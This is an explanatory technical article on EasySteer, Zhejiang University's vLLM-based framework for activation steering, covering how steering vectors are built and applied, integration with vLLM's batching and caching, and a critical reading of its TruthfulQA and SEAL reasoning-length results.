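# EasySteer: Zhejiang University's vLLM-based framework for activation steering of language models

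## What activation steering is and what EasySteer was built to fix

EasySteer is an open-source framework for activation steering, a way of changing what a large language model writes by editing the numbers it computes as it runs. The model's weights, the values set during training, don't change. Haolei Xu, Yongliang Shen and six colleagues at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, China, released EasySteer in September 2025. It works inside vLLM, a widely used open-source engine that runs language models at high throughput, meaning it generates many tokens per second across all the requests in a batch. Existing steering tools made a model's internals easy to reach but generated text slowly, and the Zhejiang group wanted the same access inside an engine designed for speed.

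### How adding a vector changes the text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers. An embedding layer turns each token into a list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. The list that represents one token at one layer is that token's hidden state, also called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B, a model used in the EasySteer experiments, has 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers.

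Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network then processes each token's hidden state separately. Each part computes an update and adds it to the existing hidden state through a residual connection. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) list residual connections among a transformer's main components in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. It turns these scores into probabilities, uses them to select the next token, and repeats the process with that token added to the text.

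Hidden states in a model's middle layers already carry a good deal of information about its final output. The logit lens makes this visible by applying the model's final conversion step to hidden states from lower layers. In an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, the token "CAT" shows up well before the last layer.

Now suppose that someone has found a direction in the space of hidden states that goes with some behaviour, such as refusing a request. That direction is a steering vector $v$, a list of numbers as long as the hidden state $h$. Steering adds it:

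$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A positive value strengthens the behaviour and a negative value suppresses it.

The effect is easiest to work out at the very last layer, if we ignore a normalisation step. There the score of a token $t$ is the dot product of $h$ with a fixed list of numbers $u_t$ that belongs to that token. Adding $\alpha v$ shifts the score by $\alpha\,(u_t \cdot v)$, and the odds of token $a$ over token $b$ change by a factor of

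$$e^{\alpha (u_a - u_b)\cdot v}$$

If $(u_a - u_b)\cdot v$ is 0.5, a strength of 4 multiplies the odds of $a$ over $b$ by about 7.4, and a strength of −4 divides them by the same factor. So a modest push along the right direction can change the next word, and every later word depends on that one.

In practice, people often steer in the middle layers, where the effect is harder to predict. The residual connections carry the added vector upward, but later layers also respond to it, and attention spreads its influence to the tokens that follow. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) reports a classifier that predicts whether steering will work by comparing hidden states with and without it over the first few generated tokens. On concepts it had not seen, the classifier reached a macro-F1 of about 0.7, where 1 would be perfect.

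EasySteer's authors use a more general form that covers many methods at once. Write $h_{l,i}$ for the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $l$. Then

$$h_{l,i} \leftarrow f(h_{l,i}) \quad \text{when a condition } C \text{ holds}$$

and otherwise the hidden state passes through untouched. Adding a vector is one choice of $f$; a method can also learn a more complicated $f$ from examples. The condition may hold for every token, or only for a certain token, position or stage of inference. In EasySteer such a condition is a trigger.

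A condition for steering can also depend on the hidden states. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026), which describes a later system from the Technion in Israel for running this kind of code inside vLLM, uses a published method called conditional refusal as its running example. The method reads the hidden state at layer 12 and measures its similarity to a "condition vector". If the similarity passes a threshold, the method adds a refusal vector at layers 15 to 23. Otherwise, the model runs unsteered.

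In all of these cases the weights stay the same, which is the main practical difference from fine-tuning. An operator can steer one request and not the next with a single copy of the model in memory. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *vLLM Hook v1*, which describes an IBM plug-in with similar aims, that taking a deployed model offline to retrain it disrupts everyone who depends on it.

### Why a fast engine makes hidden states hard to reach

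Anyone who serves a model to many people at once needs an inference engine, the software that groups requests into batches, decides which tokens to compute next, manages GPU memory and launches the kernels (optimised GPU routines) that do the arithmetic. Engines get their speed from a handful of techniques, and vLLM's feature list includes all of the following.

At each layer, attention needs two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token. The engine stores these in the KV cache so that it does not have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. With prefix caching, when a new request begins with the same text as an old one, the engine reuses the stored keys and values for the shared part.

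Continuous batching lets new requests join the running batch as soon as others finish. Blum and colleagues write that the engine assembles a new batch for every forward pass (one trip through all the layers). It combines prompts it is still processing with replies it is already generating, and puts all their tokens in one table with a row per token.

A CUDA graph is a recorded sequence of GPU operations. The GPU can replay it without waiting for the CPU to launch each step, but the shapes and memory addresses of the data must stay the same. The alternative is eager execution, in which the CPU launches each operation separately. This is slower but leaves gaps where other code can run.

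Those gaps matter because the usual way to steer a model is with a forward hook. Most models are written in PyTorch, a Python library for neural networks. A forward hook is a function that PyTorch calls each time a chosen layer produces output. The function can read the output or return a changed version, so a basic steering hook takes only a few lines of code.

Ordinary hooks can't run during a CUDA graph replay because no Python runs between the layers. Ko and colleagues note that the forward hooks in their own plug-in work only in eager mode, and Yu and colleagues explain that Python hooks force work back onto the CPU and push the engine onto slower paths. The hidden states themselves are available. According to Blum and colleagues, a forward pass already writes to memory every quantity that such methods use except attention scores. The hard part is running steering code at the right moment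 while still using the CUDA graph.

Eager execution solves only part of the problem, because vLLM's internal layout also complicates steering. The flattened table contains rows from many users' requests, so a hook has to select the right ones to edit. vLLM also stores each hidden state in two parts, the latest output and the running residual, which is why the steering hook in *VERS* (2026), a method for steering reasoning models, has to edit their sum.

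vLLM's cache can also interfere with steering. For *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers added forward hooks to an early-2025 version of vLLM. Their experiments took tens of minutes, compared with several hours in TransformerLens or NNsight, two popular research tools for inspecting models. That speed makes vLLM attractive for steering research, even with plain hooks. But whenever vLLM recomputed cache entries, it left out the steering, and the researchers had to watch for this. They also saw some numerical instability on long reasoning traces.

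Prefix caching creates the reverse risk, because keys and values computed under steering are wrong for an unsteered request that starts with the same text. This is not easy to work around, and OrigaMI still cannot apply different interventions to requests that share a cached prefix.

vLLM's developers could in principle have built in access to hidden states. As of November 2026, Ko and colleagues write, the standard package still does not support reading or changing them. The reason they give is economic: engines save money by dropping flexibility that was useful while people were developing the model. Someone who wants to steer inside vLLM has to modify the engine or plug into it.

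### The earlier tools and their faults

The EasySteer paper compares the framework with three other steering tools. All three run on Transformers, Hugging Face's standard Python library for loading and running models. Transformers makes it convenient to work on a model's internals, but it lacks vLLM's scheduling and memory management.

The tools offer different kinds of steering. Analysis-based methods compute a steering vector from recorded hidden states, typically by comparing texts that show a behaviour with texts that do not. Learning-based methods train a small steering function on task data while the model's weights stay frozen. Theia Vogel's repeng (2024) is analysis-based, while pyreft, the companion library to a 2024 paper on "representation finetuning" by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, is learning-based. EasyEdit2, from another group at Zhejiang University, covers both.

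| Tool | Runs on | Analysis-based methods | Learning-based methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| repeng | Transformers | yes | no |
| pyreft | Transformers | no | yes |
| EasyEdit2 | Transformers | yes | yes |
| EasySteer | vLLM | yes | yes |

EasySteer matches EasyEdit2 in its range of methods. The EasySteer paper justifies building a new framework by citing three faults in the older ones.

The most obvious problem is slow inference. Researchers have to generate and score new text for each layer and steering strength they try, so a slow tool limits how much they can test.

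They also object that the older tools cannot limit steering to particular tokens, which some methods require. SEAL, a 2025 technique for cutting needless deliberation in reasoning models, intervenes only at the boundaries between reasoning steps, so a tool that steers every token alike cannot reproduce it. The EasySteer implementation finds those boundaries by watching for the token that marks a blank line.

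The last complaint is that adding a new steering algorithm to the older architectures takes more work than it should. EasySteer provides interfaces that let users plug in new methods.

These complaints do not deserve equal weight. Anyone can time two tools on the same task, and it is easy to check whether a tool can target a single token. Ease of extension is more a matter of taste, and the people judging it here were offering a competing design.

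EasySteer shares some of its structure with *EasyEdit2* (Ziwen Xu et al., 2025), which already had one part for generating steering vectors and another for applying them, as well as a live online demo. EasySteer's clearest addition was the vLLM engine it runs on.

### The EasySteer project

EasySteer has four modules:

- The vector generation module produces steering vectors and trained steering functions, by either family of methods.
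- The vector application module applies them inside vLLM during inference. It can use several vectors in the same request.
- The resource library holds ready-made vectors for eight application domains.
- The web demonstration lets a user try steering interactively in a browser.

The EasySteer paper has two preprint versions, dated 29 September 2025 and 2 March 2026. Their speed figures differ, so a figure is hard to interpret without knowing which version it comes from. The speedup over existing frameworks reported in the March 2026 abstract is 10.8 to 22.3 times. Blum and colleagues also cite the paper as published in the system demonstrations at EMNLP 2026, a major conference on language processing held in Budapest in October 2026.

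The code is under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification. In their ethics statement, the authors ask users to restrict steering to legitimate research and safety work, and to tell end users about any change in a model's behaviour. The licence does not require either.

The code has also changed since the paper's first version. The sample program in the March 2026 version starts vLLM in eager mode, which disables CUDA graphs so that EasySteer can access the hidden states. By June 2026, the project's repository had a mode that steers with CUDA graphs enabled. Blum and colleagues tested this mode and found that it supports only some of EasySteer's features and does not support conditional steering of the kind used for refusal.

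## How EasySteer makes steering vectors, and how they compare on truthfulness

Most of EasySteer's analysis-based methods compare a positive set of texts showing the behaviour a researcher wants to steer with a negative set showing its opposite or something unrelated. EasySteer runs both sets through the model in vLLM and records the hidden states at a chosen layer and token position. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), who developed EasySteer, give several formulas for turning these hidden states into a vector.

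### Vectors from recorded hidden states

The simplest method is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which subtracts the average negative state from the average positive one:

$$v = \mathbb{E}_{x^+ \sim D^+}[h(x^+)] - \mathbb{E}_{x^- \sim D^-}[h(x^-)]$$

Here $D^+$ and $D^-$ are the two sets of text, and $h(x)$ is the hidden state recorded for text $x$.

Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. Suppose the positive texts give the states (3,1) and (5,1), and the negative texts give (1,1) and (1,3). The averages are (4,1) and (1,2), so the CAA vector is their difference, (3,−1). With a steering strength of 0.5, a new state (2,2) becomes (2,2) + 0.5 × (3,−1) = (3.5,1.5).

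CAA picks up every consistent difference between the two sets of texts, wanted or not. If most of the positive texts happen to be about sport and most of the negative ones about cooking, the vector points partly from cooking to sport. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues measured how much this can weaken steering in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026). They used a close relative of CAA to make vectors for ten concepts, first from texts on a natural mix of topics and then from texts of which about 90% shared one topic. The average score fell from 0.565 to 0.306 on AxBench, a benchmark that rates steering towards open-ended concepts from 0 to 2.

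Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. EasySteer has two versions, and both need the texts in matched pairs. Center PCA works out the midpoint $m_k$ of each pair, subtracts it from both members, and runs PCA on the results:

$$v = \mathrm{PCA}(\{h(x_k^+) - m_k,\; h(x_k^-) - m_k\})$$

Subtracting the midpoint removes what the two texts share, such as a topic. In the example, (3,1) is paired with (1,1) and (5,1) with (1,3). The centred points are (1,0), (−1,0), (2,−1) and (−2,1), and they vary most along (0.92,−0.38), about four degrees from the CAA vector.

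Diff PCA runs PCA on the differences $h(x_k^+) - h(x_k^-)$, which here are (2,0) and (4,−2). Standard PCA first subtracts the average of its inputs, and the average difference is the CAA vector. That leaves only (−1,1) and (1,−1), so the result is (0.71,−0.71), which describes how the pairs disagree. If the code skips the subtraction, it gets the same direction as Center PCA. Xu and colleagues' formula for Diff PCA is consistent with both versions.

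PCA also finds a line without saying which end of it is which. EasySteer settles this by projecting both sets of states onto the result and comparing the averages:

$$\mathrm{proj}^{\pm} = \mathbb{E}_{x^{\pm} \sim D^{\pm}}\left[\frac{h(x^{\pm})^{\top} v}{\lVert v \rVert}\right]$$

EasySteer reverses the sign of $v$ if $\mathrm{proj}^+$ is smaller than $\mathrm{proj}^-$. Suppose PCA had returned (−3,1). The positive states would project to −3.48 on average and the negative ones to −0.32. The vector would point away from the behaviour, so EasySteer would flip it to (3,−1). Without this check, a positive steering strength could suppress the behaviour it was meant to encourage.

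A linear probe is a classifier. EasySteer trains a list of weights $w$ to tell the two sets apart and then uses the weights as the vector:

$$v = \arg\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D^+ \cup D^-}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}\left(y_x,\, \sigma(w^{\top} h(x))\right)\right]$$

The label $y_x$ is 1 for positive texts and 0 for negative ones. The function $\sigma$ converts the score into a probability, and the binary cross-entropy loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}$ penalises confident mistakes. Training also includes a regularisation term that discourages large weights.

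A direction that separates two states well may be poor for steering a model between them. Suppose the group averages again differ by (3,−1), but within each group the first number has a variance of 9 and the second only 0.25. If the two numbers vary independently and follow bell curves, the weights of the best linear classifier are proportional to each difference divided by that number's variance, or (0.33,−4). The classifier gives little weight to the first number, even though the group averages differ most there.

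Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested how much this matters. They built directions ranging from a variance-adjusted classifier like this one to the plain mean difference, which is CAA's vector, and compared them at equal side effects on unrelated text. In three models, the direction that best detected true answers shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, however, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference. They calculated their probes with a formula, while EasySteer trains its own, so the result may not carry over exactly.

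The remaining analysis-based method needs no contrasting texts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that someone has already trained to rewrite a hidden state as a much longer list of features, most of them zero, and then to rebuild the state from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}} h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}} f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

When feature $k$ rises by 1, the rebuilt state $\hat{h}$ moves by exactly the $k$-th column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, so EasySteer uses that column as the steering vector. To find $k$, the user types a description of the concept, and EasySteer searches the feature labels on Neuronpedia, an online reference on the internals of language models. The user then picks a feature from the results. This is quick, but it requires an SAE for the model. Software also writes many of the labels, and if a label is wrong, the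 user gets a vector for the wrong concept.

### Steering functions that EasySteer trains

For the learning-based methods, EasySteer adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a small steering function $f_\theta$ to reduce the model's error on examples of the output that the researcher wants:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\mathcal{L}(M(x; f_\theta))\right]$$

The error $\mathcal{L}$ can measure how badly the model $M$ predicts the right reply, or how often it ranks a worse reply above a better one. EasySteer's code for this is adapted from the pyreft library.

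The three main choices of function differ greatly in size. The counts below are for hidden states of 1,536 numbers, as in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Method | New hidden state | Trained parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised additive vector (SAV) | $h + b$ | 1,536 |
| LoReFT, rank 4 | $h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$ | 12,292 |
| LM-Steer | $h + \epsilon W h$ | 2,359,296 |

SAV has the same form as CAA. Both add one fixed vector, and the only difference is that SAV learns it from examples.

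LM-Steer works at the model's last layer. It multiplies the hidden state by a trained square matrix $W$ and adds a fraction $\epsilon$ of the result back to the state, so the change depends on the state itself. But $W$ requires 1,536 × 1,536 parameters.

LoReFT (low-rank linear subspace ReFT) also makes the push depend on the hidden state, but uses far fewer parameters. The matrix $R$ extracts a few numbers from the hidden state, such as four at rank 4. The expression $Wh + b$ computes target values for them, and $R^{\top}$ maps the difference between the target and current values back into the hidden state. With rank $r$ and hidden size $d$, this takes $2rd + r$ parameters.

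A rank-1 example with two-number states shows how LoReFT differs from adding a vector. Let $R$ = (1,0), $W$ = (0,0) and $b$ = 4. LoReFT then sets the first number to 4 whatever it was before, so (2,2) becomes (4,2) and (5,1) becomes (4,1). The first number rises in one state and falls in the other, which adding the same fixed vector to both states could not do.

Steering vectors made by different methods can point in quite different directions and still work in much the same way. In a study of refusal, *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) found that vectors made in three ways had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 (1 would mean the same direction) but worked through largely the same parts of the model.

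### The TruthfulQA test

Xu and colleagues compared five of these methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaving out SAE features and LM-Steer. They used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as "What happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds?"

The test used two-fold cross-validation. The researchers made each vector from half the questions, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves. For CAA, PCA and the linear probe, they contrasted the hidden states at the final token of truthful and false answers. They trained SAV and LoReFT on questions with answers.

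They scored the results in four ways. Multiple-choice accuracy covers questions with the possible answers listed. For open answers, the model writes its own reply and another language model, DeepSeek V3.1, judges it. BLEURT is a trained metric that compares a reply with reference text. The fluency score comes from a 2022 paper on editing facts in language models and measures how varied the word sequences in a reply are. The EasySteer paper gives these results:

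| Model | Method | Multiple choice (%) | Open answers (%) | BLEURT | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | unsteered | 55.08 | 27.17 | 38.19 | 3.896 |
| Qwen | CAA | 60.10 | 30.11 | 43.33 | 4.002 |
| Qwen | PCA | 59.24 | 28.52 | 40.64 | 3.928 |
| Qwen | linear probe | 56.06 | 25.34 | 39.17 | 3.885 |
| Qwen | SAV | 59.85 | 27.17 | 39.78 | 3.601 |
| Qwen | LoReFT | 56.43 | 33.41 | 47.25 | 3.126 |
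| Llama | unsteered | 50.55 | 43.45 | 55.81 | 5.427 |
| Llama | CAA | 56.79 | 45.90 | 58.14 | 6.579 |
| Llama | PCA | 62.67 | 45.29 | 57.28 | 6.581 |
| Llama | linear probe | 56.67 | 44.31 | 56.43 | 5.517 |
| Llama | SAV | 62.18 | 43.94 | 56.18 | 5.125 |
| Llama | LoReFT | 53.12 | 44.43 | 56.79 | 4.571 |

The paper's introduction cites a 12% accuracy gain from reducing hallucinations. This gain came from using PCA with Llama on multiple-choice questions, where accuracy rose from 50.55% to 62.67%, or 99 more correct answers out of 817. When Llama wrote its own answers, PCA raised accuracy from 43.45% to 45.29%, or 15 more correct answers. The smaller gain is more relevant because people mostly use chat models to write answers.

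The researchers took the vectors from hidden states at the end of ready-made true and false answers, which may explain part of this gap. Multiple-choice questions also supply ready-made answers, while writing a true answer from scratch is harder for the model.

LoReFT shows the reverse pattern on Qwen, raising open-answer accuracy from 27.17 to 33.41%, the largest such gain in the test, while barely changing multiple-choice accuracy. Its fluency score fell from 3.896 to 3.126, which looks serious, but I would treat the score as only a loose measure of fluency. It is an entropy, so a text that never repeats itself gains one point each time its length doubles. The paper does not give answer lengths, but answers about 40% shorter would be enough to explain LoReFT's drop, and answers about twice as long would explain Llama's rise under CAA and PCA.

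CAA and PCA were the only methods that improved all four scores on both models. CAA did better than PCA on open answers for both models, even though it only subtracts two averages. The linear probe lowered Qwen's open-answer accuracy from 27.17% to 25.34%, which fits what Sadeghi and Becker found about probes and truthfulness. But on Llama, the probe's multiple-choice gain was only one question smaller than CAA's.

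### What the missing margins and baseline mean

Xu and colleagues give no error margins, but we can make a rough check from the number of questions. Both runs answer the same 817 questions, so the noise in the comparison depends on how many answers switched between right and wrong. If $D$ answers switched, chance alone typically changes the number of correct answers by about $\sqrt{D}$, and twice that is the usual threshold for statistical significance.

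PCA's 99 extra multiple-choice answers on Llama clear the bar, which would be only 57 even if all 817 answers had switched. LoReFT's 51 extra open answers on Qwen clear it too, since at most 495 answers can have switched (222 were right before and 273 after). PCA's open-answer gain on Llama and the linear probe's loss on Qwen were 15 questions each, and each would count only if no more than 56 answers had switched. The paper doesn't report how many did, so it is safest to treat both as no clear change. This check doesn't account for errors by the DeepSeek judge or luck in how the questions split into halves.

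The ranking of the methods is even less reliable. The paper doesn't report the layer, the steering strength or the version of PCA. PCA software normally returns a vector of length 1, while the length of a CAA vector depends on the data (3.16 in the worked example). The same strength can therefore change the model's activations much more with one method than with the other. PCA's lead over CAA on Llama's multiple-choice questions could be partly due to a better-tuned strength.

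The test has no prompting baseline, which is its most important omission in practical terms because the easiest way to make a model more truthful is to ask it. The paper's introduction nonetheless dismisses prompt engineering as "superficial control". Other steering researchers do include this baseline. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), for example, uses prompting as a baseline throughout because it is flexible and simple.

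Xenos and colleagues ran the comparison on TruthfulQA with the same Llama model. Their score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so it is not comparable with EasySteer's accuracy. Llama scored 51.8 unsteered, 58.7 with a short instruction in the prompt, and 80.3 with their own steering method, a refinement of CAA that filters out unrelated variation. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting lowered the score from 79.5 to 71.9, while ordinary CAA raised it to 84.8.

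So steering can beat prompting on truthfulness, at least in those tests, but EasySteer's versions might not. Which works better also depends on the task. On AxBench, prompting beat every steering method that Xenos and colleagues tried. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) presents a newer method that compares well with prompting on AxBench, but prompting did better on a test with more complex instructions.

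### Why a method can work in one place and fail in another

The missing layer is a substantive problem. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) used mean-difference vectors to change a model's next word and found that the results depended heavily on the concept. Steering towards a particular continent raised the probability of the target word by 0.77 on Llama-3.1-8B. The typical change was below 0.01 for concepts involving odd and even numbers.

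The layer mattered just as much. When Billa tried to turn completions about London into completions about Paris, steering at the middle layer, the usual choice, had no effect on either of two small models. Steering at layer 22 of 26 worked on Gemma-2-2B, which then placed Big Ben in "the heart of Paris". The middle layer did work for refusal in another of Billa's tests.

High probe accuracy doesn't identify a good layer for steering either. Billa's probe classified a concept with over 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering at the early layers did nothing. The logit lens was a better guide. The more often it already produced the right word from a layer's hidden states, the better steering tended to work. Across 24 concepts, the rank correlation between the two was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. All of those concepts had one-word answers, though, and truthfulness is harder to reduce to a single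 word.

The training texts can also show that a vector may be unreliable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that CAA is more reliable when the differences between paired texts point the same way, and that inconsistent direction reduces reliability more than inconsistent size. It measures consistency of direction as the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the final vector. In the worked example, the differences (2,0) and (4,−2) agree closely with the CAA vector (3,−1), with similarities of 0.95 and 0.99. EasySteer already records the hidden states needed for this check, so a researcher can run it before generating any steered text.

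## How EasySteer applies vectors inside vLLM, and what it has been used for

EasySteer has to add steering vectors to the right hidden states while vLLM generates text for many requests at once. SEAL, the method for cutting needless deliberation, is a good example because it steers only at certain tokens and combines three vectors. It strengthens the execution steps in a model's reasoning, which carry the solution forward. It weakens reflection steps, which check earlier work, and transition steps, which switch to another approach.

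Xu and colleagues made one vector for each kind of step, using 1,000 training problems from MATH, a competition mathematics dataset. They then applied the vectors to two DeepSeek reasoning models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

### Wrapping the model's layers

Each model family in vLLM has its own Python class for a transformer layer, and EasySteer keeps a registry of these class names. When vLLM loads a model, EasySteer prepares it for steering by wrapping every layer whose class is in the registry.

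vLLM calls the wrapper in place of the original layer. The wrapper runs that layer, extracts the hidden states from its output, applies any steering specified in the request, and returns the result in the original format. The next layer needs its input in that format, which varies by model family, with some returning a single array and others returning several bundled together.

The wrapper saves developers from editing each model family's code by hand and repeating the work as vLLM changes. A new model needs no extra code if it reuses a class listed in the registry. If its class is new, someone has to add the class name, so Xu and colleagues slightly overstate the mechanism's reach when they call it "universal". The wrapper also handles models that take both images and text.

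### Plugging in an algorithm

The steering formula is in an algorithm class separate from the wrapper, and every such class builds on a common template, `BaseSteerVectorAlgorithm`. To add a new method, a researcher writes a class that turns a hidden state into a steered one and puts a decorator (a one-line label in Python) above it. The decorator registers the class under a name that requests can use to select it. EasySteer loads an algorithm only when a request first needs it, which saves memory when many are installed.

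*VERS*, the method for steering reasoning models, shows why someone might want a new class. Its rule is

$$h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert N$$

where $N$ is a direction of length 1 and $\lVert h \rVert$ is the length of the hidden state. The push grows with the state, so a strength of 1 always adds a vector as long as the state itself. Plain addition with a fixed vector can't do that. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, the researchers used another rule: they mixed two parts of the old state with one part of the steering vector and then rescaled the result to the old length. Either formula would take only a few lines in an algorithm class.

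EasySteer's interface can also record and change router scores in mixture-of-experts models, which the three older tools do not do. Each layer of these models contains many small networks, called experts, and a router's scores determine which ones process each token. For example, a user can compare how often each expert is active on safe and unsafe prompts, then raise or lower the scores of the experts whose activity differs most.

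### What a request contains

A user describes the steering in two kinds of object. A `VectorConfig` holds the settings for one vector, and a `SteerVectorRequest` groups one or more of them. The SEAL program has three `VectorConfig` objects with these settings:

| Setting | Value for SEAL | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| `path` | one file each for execution, reflection and transition | where the vector is stored |
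| `scale` | 0.5 for execution, −0.5 for reflection, −0.5 for transition | the steering strength |
| `target_layers` | 20 | the layers where the vector acts |
| `generate_trigger_tokens` | the "\n\n" token, a blank line | the generated tokens that set it off |
| `algorithm` | `direct` | the registered algorithm |

EasySteer's program runs vLLM with CUDA graphs off, as did the steering runs in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026), a study of trained vectors. The program then passes the questions and the `SteerVectorRequest` to vLLM in the same call. The steering applies only to that call, so another call can use different vectors or none.

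### Triggers

At layer 20, a token is just a row of numbers, and the wrapper can't identify the token from those numbers. EasySteer therefore adds each token's identity to `forward_context`, vLLM's record of the batch it is processing, and marks whether the model is reading a prompt or generating a reply. A trigger can then combine conditions, such as a certain token within a certain range of positions.

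*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* includes an experiment that needs such a combination. The researchers used their own hooks to steer only the words that named an action or described the state of the blocks in a planning puzzle, and only between tokens 1,500 and 2,500 of the model's reasoning.

In the SEAL run, when the model writes a blank line, that token becomes input to the next forward pass. At layer 20, the token matches the trigger, so the wrapper adds the three vectors. The remaining layers use the altered state to predict the next token, which opens the next paragraph. At this point, a reasoning model tends to choose between a word like "Wait" and a word like "Therefore".

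The hidden state at a blank line carries information about that choice. In the *VERS* experiments, a separate model translated hidden states into written explanations. The word "Wait" appeared in 43.6% of the explanations for hidden states just before a paragraph that began with "Wait", compared with 1.7% for those just before a paragraph with no sign of doubt.

To find blank lines, the SEAL program looks for a single token, the one made of exactly two line breaks. But Qwen tokenisers often merge a full stop and the line breaks after it into a different token. In a check on Qwen3 for *VERS*, the end of the paragraph and the blank line shared a token at 295 of 297 places. The DeepSeek models in the SEAL test use a closely related vocabulary, so the program as printed would probably miss many of the boundaries it is meant to catch. Xu and colleagues call the program an illustration, and the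 setting accepts a list of tokens, so their experiment may have included the merged ones. Anyone reusing the program would need to add them.

### When several vectors meet at one position

All three SEAL vectors act on the same token at the same layer, so EasySteer needs a rule for combining them. Xu and colleagues say it can either add the changes together or choose between the vectors by priority. The SEAL program uses a setting called `sequential`, which presumably applies each vector to the result of the previous one.

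For SEAL the order makes no difference. If `direct` means plain addition, the new state is

$$h' = h + 0.5\,v_{\text{exec}} - 0.5\,v_{\text{refl}} - 0.5\,v_{\text{trans}}$$

whichever vector comes first. A user could even add the three together in advance and load the sum as a single vector. Keeping them apart is mainly a convenience, since it lets a researcher change one strength without rebuilding anything.

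Order does matter for algorithms that read the state before changing it. The earlier LoReFT example sets the first number of a state to 4. Suppose a user combines it with the steering vector (1,0), starting from the state (2,2). If LoReFT runs first, it gives (4,2), and the vector then changes that to (5,2). If the vector is applied first, it gives (3,2), and LoReFT then resets that to (4,2), removing the vector's effect. Users who mix such methods therefore have to choose the rule carefully.

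### Two hazards of steering inside vLLM

Split hidden states and lost steering, the two problems researchers had with their own vLLM hooks, affect some methods more than others. When vLLM stores a hidden state as $h = x + r$, the latest output plus the running residual, plain addition is safe because adding a vector to either part changes the sum by the same amount. Other methods can give the wrong result if a hook applies them to only one part. Suppose $x$ is (1,0) and $r$ is (1,2), so the true state is (2,2). Applying the LoReFT example to $x$ alone changes $x$ to (4,0) and the sum to (5,2) instead of (4,2). The *VERS* rule would fail similarly because it depends on the length of the whole state.

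The cache problem can arise when GPU memory runs short and vLLM discards a request's stored keys and values. To recompute them later, vLLM processes the text so far in bulk, as if it were a prompt, including the tokens the model had generated one at a time. A hook that acts only during generation would skip those tokens, so the model would continue the steered text using keys and values computed without steering. Nothing in the output would indicate the change.

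There is no evidence that EasySteer has either fault. Xu and colleagues say that the wrapper handles different output formats, which may cover the split state, but they don't discuss recomputed tokens. How EasySteer treats these tokens matters for SEAL because its trigger applies to generated tokens. A user can find out by logging where the vectors act. The *VERS* experiments included such audits, which confirmed that the hook had acted at the intended tokens.

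### What SEAL did to accuracy and length

Xu and colleagues tested SEAL on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH500, a set of 500 harder problems. They limited each answer to 8,192 tokens.

| Model | Test | Accuracy without SEAL (%) | Accuracy with SEAL (%) | Average tokens without SEAL | Average tokens with SEAL | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | GSM8K | 79.6 | 82.3 | 2,435 | 1,460 | −40.0% |
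| 1.5B | MATH500 | 70.8 | 78.4 | 3,966 | 3,075 | −22.5% |
| 7B | GSM8K | 90.3 | 88.5 | 793 | 688 | −13.3% |
| 7B | MATH500 | 86.6 | 88.2 | 3,097 | 2,577 | −16.8% |

SEAL shortened the answers in all four cases and improved accuracy in three. The EasySteer paper's introduction claims better accuracy with 40% fewer tokens, but only the first row matches that claim. The discussion of the 7B model mentions its token savings but not its lower GSM8K score.

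By the noise test used earlier, a change counts only if it is at least twice the square root of the number of answers that switched between right and wrong. The 1.5B model got 38 more answers right on MATH500. At most 254 answers can have switched, which puts the threshold at 32 or lower, so this gain passes the noise test. The 7B model gained 8 correct answers on MATH500, which would count only if no more than 16 had switched. If Xu and colleagues used all 1,319 questions in the full GSM8K test, the 7B model lost about 24 correct answers there, which would count only if no more than 144 had switched. Both of the 7B model's accuracy changes could therefore be chance.

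The token limit may explain much of the 1.5B model's improvement. A model still reasoning at 8,192 tokens never gives its final answer, so shortening the reasoning can raise the score without improving the reasoning. On GSM8K, the 1.5B model used three times as many tokens as the 7B model. If its finished answers were as long as the 7B model's, about 22% of its outputs would have had to hit the limit to produce that average. The true share is probably lower, because the smaller model's finished answers may well be longer, but even half that share would leave many outputs that SEAL could shorten enough to finish. Accuracy fell for the 7B model on GSM8K, where its answers averaged only 793 tokens, so few can have hit the limit.

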